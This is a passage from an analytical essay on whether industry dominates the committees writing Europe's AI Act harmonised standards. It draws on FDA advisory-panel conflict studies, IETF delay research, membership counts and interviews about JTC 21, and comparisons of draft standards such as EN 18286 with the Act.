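| Sponsor only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

Pham-Kanter's conclusion that exclusive ties bias votes but non-exclusive ties do not is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Judging from the p-values, the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 is only about as large as its own standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The figure for advisory boards is more striking but also imprecise, with a plausible range from roughly 1.6 to 15. A company may also invite people onto its board because they already think well of its drug, in which case the money did not create their opinion.

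Still, the finding suggests that a consultant or testing laboratory with many clients may be a safer source of knowledge than someone who depends on a single vendor. This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to standards. An FDA vote concerns one company's product, so an expert paid by both the company and its rivals has interests that partly cancel. A lax safety standard can save every vendor money at once, so an expert with ten vendors as clients has ten reasons to prefer it and no offsetting interest. The association that Lurie and colleagues found between competitor ties and favourable votes is at least consistent with that worry.

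*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review of 18 studies published in June 2026, calls the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence on members of the public who spoke at the hearings was much clearer, with financially conflicted speakers having three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Lurie and colleagues had counted 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor flew a speaker in. An enquiry open to anyone, like the one CEN and CENELEC hold on a draft, may therefore not counterbalance a committee's industry members.

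### Knowledge without a vote

The FDA's practice also bears on whether a committee can learn what firms know without letting them decide. Companies present evidence at advisory committee meetings, and an industry representative usually sits with the committee but does not vote. Federal rules bar members from meetings that could affect their financial interests, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), although the FDA has often granted exceptions. The European Commission has refused to apply conflict-of-interest rules to standards committees.

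Independent experts are easier to find in some fields than in others. In the study by Lurie and colleagues, conflicts of interest affected 51 per cent of attendances on the anaesthetics committee and 10 per cent on the reproductive health committee. Seven of the 16 committees stayed at or below 20 per cent, so Lurie and colleagues conclude that a determined agency could assemble panels largely free of conflicts. But when a committee met to discuss whether a diabetes drug damaged the heart, no cardiologist took part, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict.

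The premise that nobody can get the knowledge without the firms is too strong for drugs, but the drug system has an advantage that AI committees lack. A manufacturer that wants approval must give its trial results to the FDA, whose staff can examine them before advisers vote. Nothing obliges a vendor of CV filters to show JTC 21 its error logs, so the company can choose whether to share what it knows through its engineer on the committee.

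Reserving seats for the public does not reliably keep industry ties off a committee either. FDA committees normally include a patient representative and a consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one of the two representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 per cent the group took money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the funding changed any votes. Their count is probably low, because they treated a group as unfunded whenever they could not identify its donors. A rule that covers only a representative's personal income would miss most of these ties.

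### Who wins and how long it takes in standards committees

Research on technical standards committees comes closer to the setting of JTC 21 but does not directly measure knowledge or bias. Weiss and Sirbu (1990), in *Technological Choice in Voluntary Standards Committees*, studied how committees chose between competing technologies. The size of the firms behind a technology and the written contributions those firms made both helped to predict which technology won. Written contributions take money and staff, but they also contain arguments and data. A large firm that wins by submitting more papers may have worn its opponents down or informed them, and the correlation does not show which.

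In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) examined delay in committees of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the standards that let computers exchange data over the internet. The war-of-attrition model predicts delay when companies have much to gain from winning. Academic and government researchers dominated the task force in its early years, and companies moved in during the 1990s. Simcoe measured this change by the share of commercial addresses on each working group's mailing list, and called that share the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

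Some topics take longer because they are hard, regardless of who participates, so Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the same working groups publish. These documents go through the same review but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. In the June 2010 version of the article, which draws on 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to these documents. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points, which corresponds to roughly eight extra months for standards that took a little over two years on average.

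The estimated delay is positive under every method, but its size varies. It drops to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 days when he allows for authors who move a controversial proposal onto the standards track without endorsement. The delay was greatest in applications and data transport, where the technology was changing fastest and a standard was most likely to conflict with somebody's product. AI looks more like those fields than like the settled lower layers of the internet.

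In Simcoe's model, a slower process can produce a better standard, because the technology improves while the committee argues and a committee with more conflict holds out for a better proposal. That gain may disappear if members settle by including everyone's options. Simcoe did not measure the quality of the final standards.

Quality is the main question for a safety standard, and compatibility standards give limited guidance on it. Two companies whose devices cannot connect will lose customers, so both want a standard that works. But a vendor whose biased CV filter passes a lax standard may not lose customers, because the filter still produces a ranked list.

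Simcoe's results on authors from universities and non-profit organisations may be more useful for designing a committee. Their proposals for standards took about five months longer than those of commercial authors, after the same adjustment for routine delays. Within the same working group, the gap shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant. Simcoe argues that these authors take longer because they usually work on only one or two standards and have little to trade. However good its expert's evidence, a consumer organisation with one expert in JTC 21 cannot license a patent or give way on one standard in return for support on another, as a large company can.

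## Who writes the European AI standards: counts and interviews

Outsiders cannot look up how many JTC 21 experts work for companies. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent. The European Commission has access to an internal list, but told the Ombudsman that the list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. People have therefore counted in other ways to find out whether business has a majority, and they have reached different answers.

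### Rival counts

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, reports that most of the people it identified as involved in JTC 21 worked for companies or consultancies. The Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added people whom other posts or conference biographies described as involved. Of the 143 people they found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 worked at universities or think tanks, and 13 in civil society organisations. The published breakdown does not categorise the other 29.

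In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, the European Commission initially acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants. Officials put the number of registered experts above 200 but had no official breakdown.

The European Commission later gave the Ombudsman a different account, based on a questionnaire about members' nationality, gender and interests that a task group on inclusiveness within JTC 21 had sent out on 14 March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not report how many people answered or what share of the membership they were, and the full results are on a platform that the public cannot access.

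Both figures could be accurate, partly because one survey might count a self-employed consultant as a consultant and the other as an independent. If the 29 people without a category all belong to the Commission's four groups, those groups have 65 of the 143. Moving seven of the 24 consultants into "independents" would then give the groups 72, a majority.

The result also depends on who answered. Suppose that JTC 21 had 150 experts from business and 100 from elsewhere, and that 40 per cent of the business experts and 80 per cent of the others filled in the form. Business would then account for 60 of the 140 answers, and would seem to make up 43 per cent of the committee when its real share was 60 per cent. A trade union representative leads the task group, and members who care about inclusiveness may have been more willing to reply, but without a response rate this is a guess. The membership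 was also growing. CADE's report on a plenary meeting in May 2025, *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, gives a figure of more than 300 experts from 24 countries.

A third count used the committee's own records. Gornet joined the French standards body in January 2023 and studied JTC 21 from the inside for a doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). Membership gave Gornet access to the list of 218 people registered with Working Group 4, which deals with "foundational and societal aspects" and was drafting a general standard on trustworthy AI. Gornet and a colleague looked up each person's employer and found that almost a third worked for transnational companies and three in four were from the private sector.

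The three-in-four figure overstates the share of business, because "private" means everyone outside government and academia, including trade unions, consumer groups and the standards bodies. It also makes the questionnaire's result look high. If government and academia supplied only a quarter of the group, civil society and independents would have to supply more than another quarter, or about 55 people, for the four to form a majority. Consumer, worker and similar partner organisations had 12. Others may have registered through their national bodies, but the gap is large given that the group's subject should attract them.

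The LinkedIn search probably has its own bias and may over-represent consultants and people who do very little. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants who sell advice on standards have a commercial reason to advertise their membership. One of Gornet's interviewees listed publicity on LinkedIn among the benefits of taking part, and another complained about people who advertise their role online without ever having contributed.

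### The national committees

Membership of the national mirror committees may matter more, since they decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three that publish their members. In France, industry made up more than half of the committee, academics and researchers 18 per cent and civil society 4 per cent. Of the British committee's 89 members, over half came from industry, about one in five were academics and two came from civil society. (The United Kingdom remains a full member of CEN and CENELEC despite leaving the EU.) In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and the list included more branches of Philips, the Dutch electronics company, than civil society organisations.

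These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count because they are based on published lists, though the campaigners still decided who counted as industry. Committees that publish their membership may also differ from those that don't. But the French and British committees matter even if they are not typical, because CEN and CENELEC weight votes by country and the two countries supplied 69 of the 218 people Gornet found in Working Group 4, 49 of them from France.

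### Who does the writing

Most registered experts do not write anything. An official who works with one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work, and that "people who actually write the standards, it is maximum five". One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about fifteen people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups. The rest read the documents and report to their employers. Each estimate comes from one anonymous person, but other interviewees described a handful of people trying to cover every group. If five people write a text, one company engineer is a fifth of the drafting team, and whether business has 45 or 55 per cent of the registered members hardly matters.

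No study has established who employs these few authors. The interviews suggest they are the people who can spare the time. One interviewee spent 300 hours a year on a single working group, and another had up to eleven hours of meetings a week across the European and international committees. Large companies pay staff to do this and can assign several people to it. Academics often do it as unpaid overtime, and some told Gornet they were putting their careers at risk, because standards are anonymous and do not count as publications.

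Experts join through national bodies, so a large company with offices in five countries can also join five of these bodies. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that one expert had defended a comment from another country's expert when both worked for the same company. An anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then discovering that "they all have the same line manager". Introductions at meetings give a person's name and country but not their employer.

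This matters because the committee decides by consensus, which Gornet's interviewees described as a large majority, usually around two-thirds, with no strong and well-argued opposition. Seven similar opinions from seven countries look like broad agreement, even if one employer settled all seven in advance. In the earlier example, five firms each had one vote on a safety standard, and four had to agree. If the weakest firm controlled two of the five votes, the others could no longer overrule its objection.

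Still, a company that speaks in a working group must also persuade a country's mirror committee to get that country's vote. The recollections, from a consumer advocate and an anonymous expert, are good evidence that the practice exists, but they don't show how often it happens or whether it has changed a clause.

Consultants may represent companies in countries where those companies have no office. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people in JTC 21, and consultants do not have to disclose publicly which clients they represent. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies on their behalf. The report does not identify a client or a contract, so this remains a suspicion, and the lack of required disclosure makes it very hard to test. By contrast, researchers could study consulting fees on American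 drug committees because members had to declare them.

Company employees also hold some of the most important posts. When Corporate Europe Observatory wrote its report, Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position. But Gornet's interviewees said that debates often depart from the plan, and that the heads then have to improvise within that position.

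According to the European Commission, Working Group 2, which develops the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, is convened by Small Business Standards, the EU-funded organisation for small firms. A convenor coordinates a group's discussions, while an editor collects the comments on one standard and directs its drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that JTC 21's editor for quality management worked for Microsoft. The quality management standard, EN 18286, therefore seems to have come from a group convened by Small Business Standards, with a Microsoft employee as editor for at least part of the time.

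Some of the wording comes from people who may never have joined JTC 21. In autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled texts from the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to a progress chart. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of the international texts, and six of these editors represented companies. The EU-funded organisations for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment have no automatic right to take part at the international level, so they may first see a passage when its authors consider it settled.

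### What companies contribute

Most of the evidence about what happens in meetings comes from interviews. Galvagna (2023) interviewed seven named people in spring 2022 for *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Three worked for consumer or union organisations, three for companies (including Huawei and Ernst & Young) and one for a university. A workshop in June 2022 had 25 participants, fewer than half of whom contributed to the discussion. JTC 21 had only just begun work, and most of the experts Galvagna approached declined to talk. A research laboratory run by IBM and the University of Notre Dame paid for the project.

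Gornet's interviews are more recent and cover more people. Between April and October 2024, Gornet and the sociologist Hélène Herman interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts for thirty minutes to three hours each. They chose people from universities, consumer groups, public authorities, small firms and large technology companies, and promised them anonymity. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) is an earlier version of the study.

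Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people, several of them anonymously. The named interviewees include the committee's chair and people from a trade union federation, a consumer organisation and a civil liberties group, but nobody who spoke as an employee of a large technology company. The report is therefore better evidence of how critics see the companies than of what the companies intend. Anonymity lets people speak frankly about colleagues they still work with, but it also prevents readers from judging whether a speaker resents losing an argument in the committee.

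The interviews suggest that much of what companies bring to JTC 21 is their existing internal policies, rather than the knowledge of the technology that their defenders usually cite. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it and so shape the draft that everyone else works on. This helps, because somebody has to write the first draft and the policy may have been tested by years of use. It also makes it easy for a company's current practice to become the standard. Shrishak pointed out that the closer the standard is to the policy, the easier it is for the company to comply.

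Some participants doubted that the committee had much technical knowledge. National bodies generally admit anyone who pays the fee. One of Gornet's interviewees had met people who joined a group on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to find out what it was. Another, an experienced standards specialist, admitted to being "technologically obsolete". A third relied more on knowledge of EU law than of AI. Gornet found that about as many of the experts specialise in management and standards procedure as in computer science. Companies may still have useful knowledge but not send the people who have it.

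The head of a small company gave the clearest account of shaping a standard to suit a product. This person told Gornet that including the company's own definitions in a standard creates a more favourable market, because the company can then tell customers that its product does exactly what the document describes. Replacing large companies with small ones would therefore not remove this incentive. Another interviewee explained that a standard never names a product, but the people writing it can word a requirement so that a product under development will meet it.

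Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the EU-funded consumer organisation, told Galvagna that industry representatives tend to interpret vague legal requirements in line with what companies already do. Her examples came from products other than AI. When a committee set maximum surface temperatures for household appliances, the industry members kept to existing norms, although ANEC had evidence from burns hospitals that these were unsafe. Giovannini believed they did so because of the cost of thicker or different materials. Most of the people drafting a standard for lifts came from five leading manufacturers. They set the colour contrast of the buttons too low for visually impaired people, and the Commission declined to cite the standard.

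The lift standard nearly meets the test for capture set out earlier, because its text fell short of a benchmark, the law's accessibility requirement. But the account comes from a participant who opposed the manufacturers, and the manufacturers' reasons are unknown. Galvagna also wrote in 2023 that nothing suggested JTC 21 had this problem, though there was little text at that stage in which it could have appeared.

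Interviewees disagree about why AI standards contain so few firm limits. The chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer "best practice rather than enforceable requirements". One of Gornet's interviewees said that the largest technology companies share an interest in empty standards, or no standards at all.

Galvagna found another explanation. Experts with very different employers felt that a private committee had no right to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. James Davenport, a mathematician at the University of Bath, gave the example of recruitment software. No British or EU law specifies whether a shortlist should have equal numbers of men and women, match the proportions among the applicants or follow some other pattern. Davenport thought it unreasonable to ask a committee to settle what legislators had left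 open, and the trade union representative also wanted standards not to cover matters that belong in law. The lack of a bias threshold in a standard is therefore weak evidence of industry capture, because a committee without companies might well have left it out too.

### Small firms

Small companies have good reasons to want a clear standard. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study based on in-depth interviews with organisations that build AI, argues that well-designed standards lower the cost of complying because companies don't have to do expensive research to develop their own solutions. According to one of Gornet's interviewees, JTC 21's general standard on trustworthy AI was similarly meant to spare small companies in particular from reading dozens of documents. Another reported that the draft already contained hundreds of requirements.

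Taking part requires a lot of time from small companies. One interviewee spent 300 hours a year on a single group, or about a day a week, and JTC 21 has five groups. That interviewee, the same small-company head who spoke about definitions, still thought that even the smallest firm could have a seat if it put in the time. In this interviewee's account, the balance of power changed once large companies realised who was writing the standard, and the small company could advise them on how to comply. Another interviewee thought that European companies could not compete with the American and Chinese giants. The optimistic account comes from someone who managed to take part, and recruiting interviewees from the committee would miss the owners of companies that could not spare an employee for a day a week.

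### Changes won by civil society

Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in JTC 21's drafts, but the report cites no clause that they changed. The best examples of such influence come from other standards bodies. Ansgar Koene of Ernst & Young chaired a group on algorithmic bias at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He told Galvagna that members without a computing background had the idea for two annexes, one on cultural differences in what counts as bias and one on how different legal systems treat it. He said the standard would not have included them otherwise. In an ISO group, a trade union expert helped shape the programme of work and drew attention to its effects on employment.

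Other efforts achieved little. The same union expert, Philippe Saint-Aubin, commented on a 60-page standard and found the union's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled a standard on which ANEC worked for six years and changed one line. David Filip, a Huawei employee who takes part in JTC 21, told Galvagna that engineers from industry are also "lucky" if one to three lines of their work survive the editing, so these examples don't prove that industry ignores everyone else. To show that civil society does worse, a researcher would need to know how many changes each side proposed and how many the committee accepted.

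CEN and CENELEC hold records that could help answer this. The European Commission confirmed that minutes listing attendees go onto the committee's platform after each meeting, and Gornet describes hundreds of documents there, including proposals for the standards. Someone with access could match speakers and proposals to employers, then compare successive drafts to see whose wording survived. Simcoe could study delay in internet standards because the Internet Engineering Task Force's drafts and mailing lists were available. A researcher has to join JTC 21 to see the equivalent material, and then may not share working documents outside the committee.

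## How the draft AI standards compare with the law

A standard can be strict or weak whether or not company employees wrote it, so judging the work of JTC 21 requires comparing its texts with the Act. Outsiders cannot yet do this for most of the AI standards, because CEN and CENELEC keep working drafts confidential until the enquiry. The clearest comparison is of a finished text, ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard on how an organisation should manage AI. The Commission assessed whether it could serve as the standard for Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management.

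Reusing it would have spared JTC 21 from writing its own text and let a company that sells on several continents keep one set of procedures for all of them. It would also have suited the companies whose employees edit international AI standards. Large firms plausibly wanted this outcome, but that is an inference from who stood to gain, since the minutes that might show who argued for it are confidential.

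### Risk to the company and risk to the applicant

International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Under this approach, a risk is anything that could keep an organisation from reaching its goals, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a big customer.

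The AI Act focuses on the people a system affects. Like the Act, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, treats risk as the probability and severity of harm. It defines harm as "injury or damage to health or interference with the fundamental rights" of a person or group, or damage to property or the environment.

Suppose employers run 10,000 qualified women a year through the CV filter that shortlists 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. Repairing the filter would cost the vendor €60,000 a year in extra data and testing. Its lawyers expect a discrimination claim costing €200,000 about once every twenty years, or €10,000 a year on average. If the vendor considers only its own objectives, the repair costs six times what it saves. The vendor could also remove almost all of its own risk by buying insurance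 or by requiring its customers, by contract, to pay for any claim.

Under the Act's definition, the harm is that the filter keeps about 600 women off a shortlist every year. That harm is close to certain, and the insurance policy does not reduce it. The vendor would have to narrow the gap or justify it on grounds other than its own finances.

The two approaches can lead to the same result. If claims came every second year, the vendor would lose €100,000 a year on average and would repair the filter out of self-interest. A company can also make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives. The approaches differ most where victims seldom complain, as with rejected applicants, who rarely learn how the software ranked anyone else.

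The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because of this difference in ideas of risk and because its management system has a different overall purpose. Regulators and manufacturers have had a similar dispute over ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. The JRC brief raises the related problem that international standards often focus on the organisation, whereas the Act regulates each product, and a well-managed company can still sell a badly biased filter.

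The JRC did, however, find some of the technical and organisational clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 useful, so it did not recommend discarding the standard. The draft of EN 18286 accordingly takes many of its definitions from the text common to all ISO management standards, and an annex shows how the draft's clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can probably keep much of its paperwork.

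The draft departs from ISO's vocabulary where the Act requires something different. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. The customer for a CV filter is the recruiter, who may be happy with a biased ranking. The draft instead defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Its definition of severity for harm to fundamental rights covers how many people are at risk, whether the harm can be undone, and whether children are among those affected. A note adds that the definition does not imply a numerical measure, so two companies could still judge the same harm differently.

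The national bodies held an enquiry from November 2025 to February 2026 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. If they adopt it, a vendor could advertise that it follows a European standard on AI management, but this would give it no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

### Requirements, recommendations and results

In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet before it can claim to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the company may decline to follow, and "can" describes a possibility. As the JRC brief points out, a document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity.

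A clause can also concern either what the company does or what its product achieves. Four possible clauses for the CV filter show how much this matters:

| | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The provider should compare shortlisting rates for men and women | The gap should not exceed 3 points |
| Requirement | The provider shall compare shortlisting rates for men and women | The gap shall not exceed 3 points |

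A filter with a 6-point gap violates only the clause at the bottom right. Under the process requirement, the vendor can sell the product once it has measured and recorded the gap.

A standard may be good without containing a number. A limit of 3 percentage points on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates may make sense for 10,000 applicants but be meaningless for 40, where chance alone produces larger gaps. A vendor could also meet the limit by shortlisting only 24 per cent of the men, without shortlisting any more women. The JRC accepted that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and it took much the same view of robustness measures, human oversight and the events that a system must log.

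Its alternative was to regulate how the provider chooses. On accuracy, standards should ensure that the provider's metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective", and should set out the criteria for choosing them and the evidence to keep. On risk management, standards should define both processes and outcomes, and providers should show by testing that their safeguards work. For the CV filter, such a clause might require the vendor to set a maximum gap before testing, justify it by its effect on applicants, and hold back any version that exceeds it. The vendor would still choose the maximum, but could no longer pass just by recording the test result.

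A draft standard falls short of the Act if a vendor can conform to it just by accurately describing a poor product. The lack of a bias threshold does not show that a draft falls short, because the Commission's scientists did not expect a threshold for every system.

Some passages in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 are open to that criticism. Its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights are in an "informative" annex, which isn't binding unless a clause in the main text makes it so. According to a note in the definitions, verifying that a company has controlled risks to fundamental rights "can include" steps such as consulting people who may be affected, testing under real conditions and review by independent experts. A vendor that takes none of the listed steps has therefore not breached the note. The final text may differ, and the standard on risk management may require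 some of these steps.

### What the Commission found in the drafts

In February 2025 the European Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards together. About a dozen officials from its digital department and its Joint Research Centre compared them with the checklist that the Commission will also use before citing them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

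This is the closest thing to an official comparison of the drafts with the law, but the reply is frustratingly brief and does not state whether the requirements were too general or too detailed. Too general seems more likely, because the JRC had warned a few months earlier against requirements that are "overly abstract or open". But vague requirements would not prove industry influence. A vendor who wants freedom in how to comply will favour them, but experts will also write them when they cannot agree on a method or do not know one.

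The checklist makes drafting difficult. Under it, a standard should neither interpret legal requirements nor repeat them unsuitably. A clause that only requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy repeats the Act, but one that sets the largest acceptable gap between men and women comes close to interpreting it. Requirements should also concern the product and not the company's competence or resources, which is hard to achieve in a standard on quality management. The draft of EN 18286 has separate clauses on resources and competence, but the Commission still cited the final standard, so it evidently applies the checklist with some flexibility.

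In autumn 2025, JTC 21's cybersecurity group sent its draft to the Commission before the enquiry. The Commission listed improvements that the text needed before it could support a presumption of conformity. In response, the drafting team began what the European Trade Union Confederation's AI standards newsletter, which JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness reviews, described in December 2025 as a comprehensive redraft. The JRC had observed in 2024 that existing work dealt with attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (tampering with the training data), mostly as guidance. Guidance cannot support the presumption, so relying on it may have been one of the draft's faults.

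According to the newsletter's summary, the draft standard on bias will cover assessing and treating bias, including bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, judged against their own specifications for the system. The Act requires providers to look for biases that could harm people, whether or not the provider and the deployer object to them. The word "including" leaves room for those biases, and a later draft may be worded better. If the final text covered only bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, it would bring back the organisation-centred idea of risk that the Commission rejected in ISO/IEC 42001.

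### The fast track

JTC 21 was already behind schedule in 2024. The JRC reported that experts had struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover, and that this had tested "the limits of decision-making processes". The committee then missed its April and August 2025 deadlines.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, intervened twice that autumn. On 30 September they barred JTC 21 from registering new projects outside the Commission's request until it had dealt with the enquiries on the requested standards, according to the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October they adopted two further measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Small groups of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the national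 bodies voted for a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.

Normally the working group revises a draft after the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC explained that under the fast track, which skips the formal vote, JTC 21 would instead address the comments in the next version of the standard. It would begin preparing that version as soon as it had published the first. A consumer group that found a lax clause during the enquiry could therefore convince every expert in JTC 21 and still see the clause published, and perhaps cited, before anyone corrected it.

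The small drafting groups also shift influence away from the working groups, which would receive the six drafts "for information and final comments" after others had settled most of the wording. This may mostly have formalised an existing habit, since interviewees had already described a committee in which a handful of people do the writing. Still, the experts who are "already active" are those whose employers or finances allow them to take part.

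Some experts in the working groups objected, according to ETUC, which did not give their reasons. The committee's chair responded with a plan for carrying out the decisions, meant to take the objections into account. CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They had consulted the funded stakeholder organisations, and anyone could still comment in the enquiry. The Commission supported the measures and promised to assess every requested standard before its enquiry. That promise matters because it puts an official check before public comments lose their effect.

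The first standard, EN 18286, does not seem to have used the shortcut, since its catalogue entry records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. Perhaps the national bodies did not approve the draft in the enquiry, or the committee wanted to deal with the comments before publication.

Even before the fast track, the group working on risk management set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner. It planned to return to them in 2026. Vendors could use such a catalogue to see which dangers to look for, and without it they may never test for a danger they haven't thought of.

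### Where each standard stands

In December 2025 the drafts were at very different stages, as ETUC reported:

| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (prEN 18286) | In enquiry, with a closing date of 22 January 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Group reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
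| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Editorial team relaunched, enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | In redrafting after the Commission's review |
| Datasets | Working draft expected around the new year, "more contributions needed" |
| Bias | Working draft expected around the new year |

Ten months later the Commission had cited EN 18286, according to Digital Policy Alert, but the European Parliament's research service still listed the others as under development, a label that applies until a draft is published. Some may have completed their enquiries by then, but none of the others had been published or cited, and the technical boards' target date was about two months away.

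EN 18286, the first standard, changes less for vendors than CEN and CENELEC claimed when they announced it with the sentence "This standard changes everything" (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The October 2025 draft lets a provider choose how to meet each essential requirement, using cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions. The draft gives the example of a maker of fall detectors that uses a method developed internally or recommended by an industry body. There is not yet a cited standard for accuracy, data or human oversight. If the final text kept this clause, a company that follows EN 18286 today has to meet those requirements with other standards or its own methods, which will often be the ones it already uses. It gets no presumption of conformity for them, but incumbents' current practice is the default until the other standards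 arrive.

For Article 17, the Commission refused a ready-made international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and insisted on one built around harm to people. This probably caused some delay, since ISO/IEC 42001 was available more than a year before the first deadline and its replacement, EN 18286, appeared 15 months after it. But quality management is only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request, so accepting ISO/IEC 42001 would have left nine uncovered. The JRC also found that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. The refusal therefore explains little of the delay that led legislators to postpone the Act's high-risk obligations.

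### Did companies delay the standards on purpose?

Companies that dislike the high-risk obligations had a motive to delay the standards. That motive grew stronger for a time after November 2025, when the Commission proposed that the obligations apply only once standards and other support were available. Under that proposal, a slow committee could have postponed the law directly. The proposal cannot fully explain the delay, because JTC 21 had missed both deadlines before it appeared, but some companies may already have expected late standards to lead to a postponement.

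At the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission's representatives instead blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. This is consistent with other details: the dataset group was still appealing for contributions, the editorial team for conformity assessment had to start again, and some of the experts Gornet interviewed admitted that they knew more about procedure or law than about AI. There was also little experience of covering fundamental rights in risk-management standards for products, and the JRC regarded this part of the work as novel.

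A shortage of expertise does not clear the companies of blame for delays, however, because they employ many of the experts. A firm that sends nobody to the dataset group slows the work just as one that files fifty objections does, but its absence leaves no trace. The motive behind the 400 requests about risk management is also unclear. They may have come from people who wanted to stop the standard, or from people who had found 400 real faults in it. Only a record of who made each request, and what became of it, could show which.

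The working group approved the draft of EN 18286 unanimously on 14 October 2025. This is some evidence against obstruction, at least on this text, because no company in the group was still opposing it. According to CEN-CENELEC, the consumer organisation ANEC had contributed from the beginning. Unanimity is weaker evidence of quality, because members may also accept a text that requires little of them, as in the example of the five firms.

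On this evidence, lack of expertise and honest disagreement explain most of the delay better than deliberate obstruction does. Obstruction remains possible, but the only evidence for it is a motive, which would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. That test requires proof of intent and of an effect on the outcome.

Companies now have less incentive to delay the standards. Legislators refused to make the start of the obligations depend on when the standards are ready, and set fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. The Commission is also drafting interim guidelines in case the standards are late, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Following guidelines does not give a company a presumption of conformity, so a company that held up a standard now would face the same obligations with less legal protection, unless it could count on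 legislators to postpone the dates again.

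## Case histories from car safety and emissions

Companies have barely begun to use the AI standards, so nobody can measure how the standards affect job applicants. Car standards date back to the 1960s, and crash statistics show what happened to people afterwards. The American regulator also keeps public files of carmakers' requests, a kind of evidence that JTC 21 keeps confidential.

### The first American rules

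In September 1966 the US Congress passed a law requiring safety standards for new cars, and gave officials until 31 January 1967 to issue the first ones. They had to base these on existing standards, such as those of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), according to the encyclopedia.com entry *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. SAE is a professional association whose committees include many engineers from carmakers and their suppliers. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained in a 1972 letter that officials had also asked the public for suggestions.

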